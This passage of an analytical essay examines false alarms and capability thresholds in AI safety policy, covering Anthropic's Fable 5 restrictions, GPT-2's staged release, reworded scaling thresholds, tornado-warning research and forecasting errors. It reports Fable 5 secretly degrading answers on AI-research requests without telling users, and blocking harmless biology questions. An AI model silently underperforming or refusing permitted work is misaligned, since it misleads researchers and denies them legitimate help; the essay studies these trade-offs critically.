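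Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* shows how broad such a restriction can be. Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not recommend the model for professional biology research or drug development. Users whose requests are blocked can usually get an answer from a weaker Claude model. They lose the difference between the two models, which the product head put at 10 to 20 points on tests at launch. A web page or file that Claude reads can trigger the block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

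### When Claude stopped helping with AI research

Fable 5 also came with a restriction on AI research. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the announcement from Anthropic's safety report in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Because recent models could accelerate their own development, Anthropic had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at building the most advanced language models, such as work on large-scale training systems or AI chip design. Users would not be able to tell when Claude was limited in this way.

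Many researchers objected. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports critics' fears that the limits, and especially the secrecy, would prevent academic research. The secrecy was arguably worse than the limits, because researchers who see a refusal can switch to another model, while those who unknowingly get a degraded answer may build an experiment on it and blame their own idea when it fails. Within days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible, according to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026).

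According to Anthropic's help page, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 still block "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks", including distributed training infrastructure, chip design and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Anthropic charges for blocked requests in this category and in biology even when Claude refuses before writing anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and reports that mistaken blocks are rarest in the categories where it charges this way.

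Anthropic introduced this block months before it announced that it had met its AI research threshold, and its plans for the threshold didn't require the block. The block is still a rare example of a company restricting outsiders' AI research because of what its models can do. If Anthropic had overestimated Fable 5's research ability, the block would have hurt outside researchers most. But Anthropic also had a commercial motive, because the block helps enforce its existing ban on customers using Claude to develop competing models. That gives Anthropic less reason to check whether the danger behind the block is real.

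Safety researchers can lose access too. Those who study how a model behaves may never work on chip design or large-scale training, but anyone testing a safer training method on a large model could well be stopped by Fable 5's block. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new secure systems first, in August, which shortened the wait for safety researchers but didn't eliminate it. OpenAI also restricted use of Astra for an initial period before making it widely available to its own staff as a coding agent.

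### Ground lost to less careful rivals

A delay sets a company back more if its rivals keep going. In Anthropic's illustration, effective scale grows 9-fold a year. At that rate, if two companies start level and one stops all progress for two weeks, the other pulls ahead by about 9%. A stop of 27 days, as long as the gap between OpenAI's announcement and Astra's release, would put the rival about 18% ahead, and a six-month stop would give it three times the stopped company's effective scale. OpenAI lost less ground than it would have in a full stop, since much of its other work continued.

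The gap grows faster than the delay, so we can't tell much from a short pause about whether a company could withstand a long one. OpenAI's experience in August is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's collective-action argument, which is about developers who might have to stop for as long as it takes to build defences against the strongest states.

All three companies leave themselves room to respond to rivals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the same level without comparable protection. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google warns that some of its safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Google's level 4 security protects Google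 more than the public if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another company.

Google's reasoning makes false alarms less harmful, but a company can also use it to excuse ignoring a true alarm. A company will nearly always have rivals, and each can point to the others. The reasoning is also weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a thief cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere.

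Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's June restriction. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, he argued that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. Under this rule, a false alarm would restrict the leader's research, and outside researchers would lose nothing. But the frontier would stop advancing only until another company caught up, and access to the best model would help it do so. The new leader would then have to follow the rule too, and securing that agreement is the same coordination problem that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

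### Are the safeguards worth having anyway?

If a company ought to have most of these safeguards regardless of what its models can do, a false alarm wastes little. There is good evidence that this is true of security. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI needed better isolation for its experiments, however capable Astra turned out to be. Protection against theft also guards a company's most valuable property, and a company can use logs of development work to detect a dishonest employee as well as a misaligned model.

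Google's choices suggest that whether the strongest security is worth having depends on what a model can do. For models that accelerate research, Google recommends only level 3 security, partly because it expects the speedup to come from whole systems of models and working practices, which a thief could not get by copying the weights alone. For models that greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends a still lower level, judging that higher levels are probably not worth their "costs to innovation".

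The argument is weakest for halts and refusals. When a harmless model refuses to answer a biologist's question, the biologist loses the answer and nobody is safer. Halting a training run gives staff some time to improve their defences, but they could have made most of those improvements while the run continued.

Because capabilities are rising so quickly, many false alarms are just early. A company that builds a logging system a year before it needs one pays an extra year of running costs and gives up whatever else its engineers would have built. In return, it has the system ready if the next model improves faster than expected. Adopting safeguards against a specific threat early is riskier. Google may wait until a model reaches a given capability level before choosing some of its measures, because it cannot always tell in advance which will be appropriate. Anthropic has stopped listing required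 controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid.

Companies can also make false alarms less disruptive by attaching smaller measures to earlier thresholds. OpenAI describes its High level for AI research as the point by which it must have made significant progress on the security and safety work it will need at Critical. In 2025, Anthropic's policy had two levels for AI research, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The policy now has one level, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding measures. A false alarm at an early level would then lead the company to introduce some logging and access controls sooner than necessary. It would stop a training run unnecessarily only if it made another mistake at a higher level.

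## Do false alarms weaken later warnings and feed hype?

A company can lift its restrictions once it learns that an alarm was false, but people may take its next warning less seriously. Most of the good evidence on this "cry wolf" effect comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters issue thousands of warnings and can check each one against what happened.

### What happens after false tornado warnings

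About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, though this share, the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to test whether false alarms affected tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. Where it was one standard deviation higher, they expected 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also concluded that the weather service could not save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

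Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of severe storms what they had done when they heard a warning, which casualty figures don't show. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter. Yet most didn't know how high the ratio was. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although the ratio was above 50% in most areas. False alarms may change people's habits even if nobody counts them, or something else about these counties may explain the difference. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result, and note that much of the older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no effect.

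A later survey of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found none either. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. 58% of respondents agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess future warnings.

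These surveys could easily have missed a real effect. In the average respondent's county, nearly nine in ten warnings were false alarms, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning was a false alarm. Lim and colleagues therefore had few places with reliable warnings to compare with the rest. People may also misremember what they did, or say they would react more sensibly than they actually would.

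### An experiment with icy roads

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher controls the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of game money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000 (LeClerc, 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*). The best policy was to salt whenever the probability of freezing was at least 20%, since 20% of $5,000 is $1,000. In the terms used for AI safeguards, 20% was the action probability.

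A computer program advised most participants when to salt. LeClerc varied the program's caution by setting it to recommend salt at a probability of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The analysis covers 354 students, including a control group who saw only a temperature forecast.

| Program recommends salt at | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Average expected cost of a decision |
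|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

The most cautious program never missed a freeze, but its users trusted it least and made the worst decisions of the four groups. Participants with the least cautious program followed its advice no more often than the control group would have matched it by chance. The differences between the two middle settings were not statistically significant.

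Telling people the probability of freezing made a clearer difference. At the 20% setting, participants who saw the probability as well as the advice made decisions that cost $991 on average, against $1,050 for those who saw only the advice. Those who saw the probability also followed the advice more often. A false alarm may harm trust less if the forecaster gave a 30% chance of ice, because a mild night does not prove that forecast wrong.

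### How much of this applies to AI?

The weather studies are about people who receive many warnings of the same kind. In the counties that Lim and colleagues studied, the weather service had issued about twelve tornado warnings per county in five years. An AI company may only ever declare a few thresholds crossed, and each declaration concerns a different model. That is too few to calculate a meaningful false-alarm ratio, so people may remember a single embarrassing case instead.

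Outsiders also learn much less after an AI warning than after a tornado warning. People can see whether a tornado appeared, but a company that adds safeguards may never find out whether it needed them, as happened with Claude Opus 4. Critics and defenders can then keep disagreeing about whether the alarm was false.

Many of the people who act on AI warnings are company executives, officials and researchers, who can read the evidence behind a warning instead of relying on the warner's record. This should make them less prone to warning fatigue than a family deciding whether to shelter from a tornado. But sheltering takes a few minutes, while halting a training run costs a company a great deal, and people have more reason to use an old false alarm as an excuse when a precaution is expensive. Unlike the weather service, an AI company may also have a commercial motive for its warnings, because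 they are about its own product.

So we can infer little from the casualty figures about how much a false alarm would harm an AI company, and the null results do not show that it would be harmless. The lesson about probabilities is more likely to carry over. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 each explained a precaution by saying it could not rule out a dangerous ability. That wording fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% chance. A company's probability would rest on judgement rather than on the years of forecasts behind a weather forecaster's, but readers could at least compare it with what happened later.

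### GPT-2: a warning that people later mocked

The best-known false alarm in AI, if it was one, was about misuse rather than research. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in fluent English. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam or impersonate others. It first published a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

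The press reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and many researchers ridiculed the decision to withhold it. They objected that GPT-2 was mostly a bigger version of a known design and that outsiders could not check OpenAI's results without the model. Some called it a publicity stunt. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own model of about the same size, so OpenAI could no longer keep the ability from others by withholding GPT-2.

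Defenders reply that OpenAI called the staged release an experiment from the start and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. They think a laboratory should practise withholding models before it builds a truly dangerous one. The delay also gave researchers time to study how well people and software could recognise machine-written text. The abuses OpenAI described did arrive a few years later, when better and cheaper models became widely available.

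The lack of GPT-2 misuse by November is weak evidence that the alarm was false, because OpenAI's restrictions may have prevented some misuse. The stronger evidence is that no great wave of abuse followed once anyone could download the full model. OpenAI seems to have been wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about its successors.

We can't measure how much the episode weakened later warnings. People still bring it up when a company withholds a model. But this widely mocked warning did not stop governments from listening to later ones, perhaps because the models had visibly improved in the meantime. In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and OpenAI's chief executive attended.

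### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

A company that rewords a threshold after coming close to it can also lose credibility, even if it has raised no false alarm. Outsiders may conclude that the company will always change the threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research several times since October 2024.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from that month, named two abilities: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and causing a dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the acceleration would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year (35² is 1,225). In March 2025, version 2.1 turned the two abilities into separate levels.

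Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only the one for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Five weeks later, *Version 3.1* replaced that historical baseline with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. It also let a model meet the threshold by substituting for Anthropic's entire research staff. By July, *Version 3.4* had added a second baseline, the fastest rate Anthropic had observed without such contributions.

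| Version | In force from | What meets the AI research threshold | Harder or easier to meet than before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher, or two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | – |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same abilities, as two levels | About the same |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Only two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Harder, because the lower level is gone |
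| 3.1 | April 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or double the rate expected without AI, plausibly because of automation | Depends on the expected rate |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but also double the fastest rate observed without AI | Harder or the same |

The April change could raise or lower the required pace, as some invented numbers show. Let the average pace of 2018–2024 be 1, so that version 3.0 required a pace of 2. If Anthropic, with its current staff and chips, would progress at 1.4 without AI's help, version 3.1 requires 2.8. But if the easy ideas have run out and the company would manage only 0.8 without AI, version 3.1 requires only 1.6. The July change adds another yardstick, which can raise the required pace but not lower it. If the fastest pace Anthropic ever observed without AI was 1.2, the required pace in the second case rises from 1.6 to 2.4.

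A smaller change points the same way. The April wording required only that a continuation of the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, but by July this had to seem likely.

Anthropic calls the policy a living document that it will update as it learns more about AI's abilities and risks. In February it said it could not yet describe in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, and it hoped its recommendations would become more specific. The April text is more specific because it counts a speedup only if automation is a plausible cause, but it relies on a baseline that nobody can observe. Anyone can look up what happened between 2018 and 2024, but only Anthropic can estimate how fast it would have progressed without its own models. The July yardstick partly fixes this problem because it uses something Anthropic has observed.

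Mowshowitz finds the new wording on AI research harder to parse but acceptable. He objects to how companies treat thresholds in general. If a model crosses one in a seemingly harmless way, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed the threshold, he expects the company to act as if it had. He therefore thinks we can no longer infer much from a threshold about what a company will do. He accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule, but thinks companies should need far stronger reasons to change a rule when a model is about to cross it, and should sometimes obey a rule they have come to think is foolish.

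The best evidence that Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it is that it removed the entry-level researcher. This made the threshold harder to reach at a time when Anthropic thought automated research might be possible as early as 2027. But Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has written that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so it was not a hasty response to one model. The April version also added a way to meet the threshold. In November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which it probably wouldn't have done if avoiding that had been the only reason for the rewording. By then, however, the announcement no longer obliged Anthropic to stop work in most circumstances.

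A threshold can also be so vague that nobody needs to reword it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical level for this vagueness. OpenAI does not define a generation's worth of improvement, specify how many months the speedup must last, or explain how to compare one release with another. Epoch AI's estimate for one of the best-measured trends, the efficiency of algorithms in the first phase of training, has a confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. With measurements this uncertain, people could honestly disagree about whether a fivefold speedup had occurred.

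The critique instead proposes a fixed threshold, under which development should halt when an independent body finds that a model can complete tasks that take people two months with a 50% success rate. This would be easier to check than a speedup, although evaluators would still have to agree on which tasks to use. An independent judge would also help with trust, since a company could no longer settle an awkward case in its own favour. According to the critique, the safety report for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, included outside testing for every tracked category except AI self-improvement.

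### When a warning is also an advertisement

Besides causing warning fatigue, which makes people too skeptical of the next claim, a false alarm can feed hype by making them believe the current one too strongly. If a company wrongly announces that AI is automating its research, investors may fund the wrong projects, rivals may cut back on safety work to catch up, and governments may prepare for the wrong problem. This can happen even if the company adds no safeguards, so the harm from hype is separate from the harm of unnecessary restrictions. Hype and warning fatigue can also occur together, with investors believing a claim that regulators have learned to ignore.

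Critics charge that companies use warnings as marketing, because a warning that a model could escape human control also suggests that the model is impressively capable. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into fears. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues similarly objected that an open letter calling for a pause in AI training exaggerated what AI could do and distracted people from the harm AI was already causing.

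Claims about automated research are particularly easy to use both as warnings and as hype. If AI helps to build better AI, the company with the best model may pull further ahead. Anthropic's list of dangers includes an authoritarian regime that gains a self-reinforcing lead of this kind. But according to a 2023 TechCrunch report, Anthropic also presented such a lead as a reason to invest, telling investors in a pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

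Other examples are less direct. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after the publicity over GPT-2, though it may have had many other reasons. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed an unreleased internal model that Mowshowitz described as probably the best in the world. That disclosure must have interested customers and investors as well as safety researchers. Anthropic also told investors in a securities filing that it had met its research threshold.

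This evidence shows that companies can profit from such claims, but not that they make them for profit or that the claims are false. The usual reply is that warning people about your own product is a strange way to sell it, since it invites regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers. Some people who give these warnings have nothing to sell, and some give up a good position to do it, as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Mowshowitz also points out that the August report contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. The report described tests in which models hacked real websites, which an advertisement would have left out.

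A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than the tone of its warnings. OpenAI gave up a lot when it warned about Astra, because it held back its own research. Withholding GPT-2 required little sacrifice, because OpenAI was not yet selling language models. Anthropic also gave up relatively little when it made the announcement about its threshold, since few restrictions followed. That announcement's appearance in a securities filing is some evidence of sincerity, because investors can sue over false statements there. But investors can also sue over risks that a company failed to mention, so lawyers have a reason to include dangers that may never materialise.

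A company can have a motive to deny in a safety report that its model has crossed a threshold, because admitting it may create work and delay a release, and also a motive to tell investors that the model has crossed it. A reader who discounts every alarming statement as hype will therefore make mistakes too, because some of the company's reassuring statements serve its interests just as well.

### When a company denies an ability and someone finds it

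Even a company that never raises false alarms can lose people's trust if it announces that a model lacks an ability and turns out to be wrong. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed people in a region that gets tornadoes. Those who thought the warning system made many errors, whether false alarms or missed tornadoes, trusted the weather service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical storm. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, repeated false alarms about volcanoes can make people less willing to act, but a missed eruption can severely damage trust in the institution that should have given the warning.

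The icy-roads experiment supports this view less. The least cautious program missed 11 of 18 freezes, and its users still reported about as much trust as those whose program missed six. But a missed freeze cost the students at most a few dollars in prize money, and they had no reason to suspect the program was hiding something.

An AI company may save money or release a model sooner by judging a dangerous ability absent, so an honest mistake can look like concealment. The mistake is also easier to prove than a false alarm. Somebody only has to get the model to do the dangerous thing once, and thousands of people can try after a release, whereas proving an alarm false would require showing that the model could not have done it under any conditions.

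Companies can reduce the damage from their errors by correcting them before outsiders do. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low. In August it rated the risk as low and revised the February rating to low as well. Mowshowitz took the revision as a sign that there might be further errors, so even a voluntary correction did some damage. The damage would probably have been greater if an outsider had discovered the problem.

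Careful wording also helps before any error comes to light. A company that declares a model incapable of automating research loses credibility if someone later shows otherwise. If it reports that the model failed under the conditions tested, describes those conditions, and puts the chance that it missed the ability at 15%, a later discovery need not discredit it. Readers would still need to see many such estimates before they could tell whether the company misses an ability about 15% of the time when it gives that figure.

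## Which way have estimates been wrong so far?

AI companies have published too few numerical estimates of dangerous abilities for anyone to work out how often they miss such an ability. Research on forecasting and productivity provides better evidence. People have generally underestimated how well models would score on tests and overestimated how much AI was helping with their own work. Most of the evidence comes from software and mathematics, and some of it doesn't fit this pattern.

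### Forecasts of test scores

METR measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she deliberately forecast more.

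Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of the new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Going from five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of those had apparently happened with ten months left in the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) abandoned her forecast and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 12-hour figure is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so on this measurement alone the horizon might hardly have moved. METR had only 19 tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra also relied on other evidence, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. She thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on very precisely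 specified jobs like these.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

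The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

A different group's forecasts were much more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, which ran it, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best actual score was 40.7%. In August 2025, months after they made their forecasts, Todd predicted a score of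 only 32% on the same benchmark by the end of 2026.

| What people forecast | Whose forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
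| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | Too low |
| Length of tasks a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 | Too low |
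| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | Too low |

The size of the error depends heavily on who is forecasting. People who already expected rapid progress were nearly right about three of their five benchmarks, if a seven-point miss on SWE-bench Verified counts as nearly right. But even people who expected rapid progress sometimes underestimated it. Cotra came third out of the 421 and still underestimated progress a year later.

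### Why the forecasts fell short

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend, so he often chose a number halfway between. Progress stayed fast, so those forecasts were too low. He also added percentage points when he should have multiplied the score. At the low end of a benchmark, steady progress takes a score from 2% to 4% in about the time it later takes to go from 10% to 20%, so someone who adds two points each time soon forecasts far too low.

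Epoch AI confirms the speedup on several measures and dates it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also warns that those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

If progress speeds up only once, forecasters can adjust and stop underestimating it. Todd reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. But if AI keeps making AI research faster, forecasters who have just adjusted to one trend will underestimate the next.

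A low forecast also differs from a test that underestimates an existing model. Opus 4.6 was better than Cotra had predicted, and METR's test detected this. Forecast errors are the best guide to how early a company should start building safeguards, but they are less useful for judging whether a test of a current model is accurate.

### Studies of models that are already out of date

People outside AI companies often learn about AI from academic papers, many of which test old or cheap models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measure how far these papers lag behind the frontier. They searched a large database of academic work and found 112,303 papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model then used the titles and abstracts to pick out the 18,574 that tested a named model on applied work in fields such as medicine, law and coding.

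One study compared the strongest model tested in each paper it reviewed with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points, so at that pace the median paper was about a year behind. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

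This figure may be too large. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave a test date, so for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about four months. Researchers who report their dates may be more careful and use newer models, or the assumption may inflate the gap for the other papers. Many papers also name only "ChatGPT", which the main analysis counts as GPT-3.5. A more generous guess, based on when the test took place, lowers the median gap to 9.01 points. Some gap is also inevitable, because nobody can test a model better than the best one available.

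Testing an old model does no harm if readers know the model is old, but by the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw their conclusion about AI in general. Among the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. Small restrictions of this kind can combine into a large loss. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 10%, and the losses are independent, the model keeps only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its performance, though in practice one setting can partly make up for another.

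Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a study's conclusion is not necessarily wrong because it tested models behind the frontier. They did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but their analysis did not confirm this. If old models were the main reason for negative findings, we would expect that link. The audit therefore identifies a common way to underestimate AI, but does not show how often it leads to a wrong conclusion.

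A company that tests its own newest model avoids this problem, but it can still do a poor job of eliciting what the model can do. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found that better elicitation changed the results on some agent tasks much more than a newer version of the model did. A regulator who relies on published studies may face both problems.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

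The best evidence of overestimation comes from an experiment in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took two hours on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed. When it was, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

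Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had a detailed description of the study, also predicted time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been small. The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers already knew them very well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for coding exercises by 21% and 56%. The 56% figure came from an exercise to write a very basic web server, a kind of program a model has probably seen many times in training. METR (2025) was more confident that people are bad at estimating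 how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows developers down.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on task time.

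METR still thinks these estimates are probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people.

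A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on four of ten equally long tasks and 5% on the other six. The average saving across all ten is 23%, but if a developer submits only the six tasks where AI helps little, the trial finds a saving of 5%.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that more recent models do speed developers up materially, and that this kind of trial had become unreliable. So although the developers in early 2025 overestimated how much AI sped them up, anyone who still cited their slowdown a year later as evidence about current models probably underestimated it.

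METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anybody to give up AI. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because every participant worked on the same task, nobody could hold back the jobs that suit AI best. But the pilot covers only one task, whose result a computer can easily measure, and it compares two models with each other, so it does not show how much either helps compared with no AI.

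### Surveys of personal speedup

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI affected their speed and the value they produced, two measures that people often confuse. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, and truthfully report an enormous speedup, even though the project barely needed a dashboard.

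Even the figures for value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group. Those estimates may be more accurate because the employees know about the 2025 trial, or the employees may have overcorrected for it.

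Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's trial found a slowdown. They were different people doing different work, so the trial does not prove them wrong. The trial is the only study METR knows of that compared what people reported with what researchers measured in the same group.

The developers in the trial believed they needed 80% of the usual time but needed 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents exaggerated by the same factor, a reported threefold speedup would really be about twofold. But nobody knows whether the factor is the same for people with better tools and more practice. Self-reports of large speedups, including those from Anthropic's staff, are a reason to measure further but a poor basis for a precise estimate.

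### Sakana's automatically written code

An AI system's results can also look better than they are. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system that wrote low-level code for Nvidia's chips. According to Sakana, the code ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software library for such work. Speedups that large would have mattered for automated AI research, because faster code allows more experiments on the same chips.

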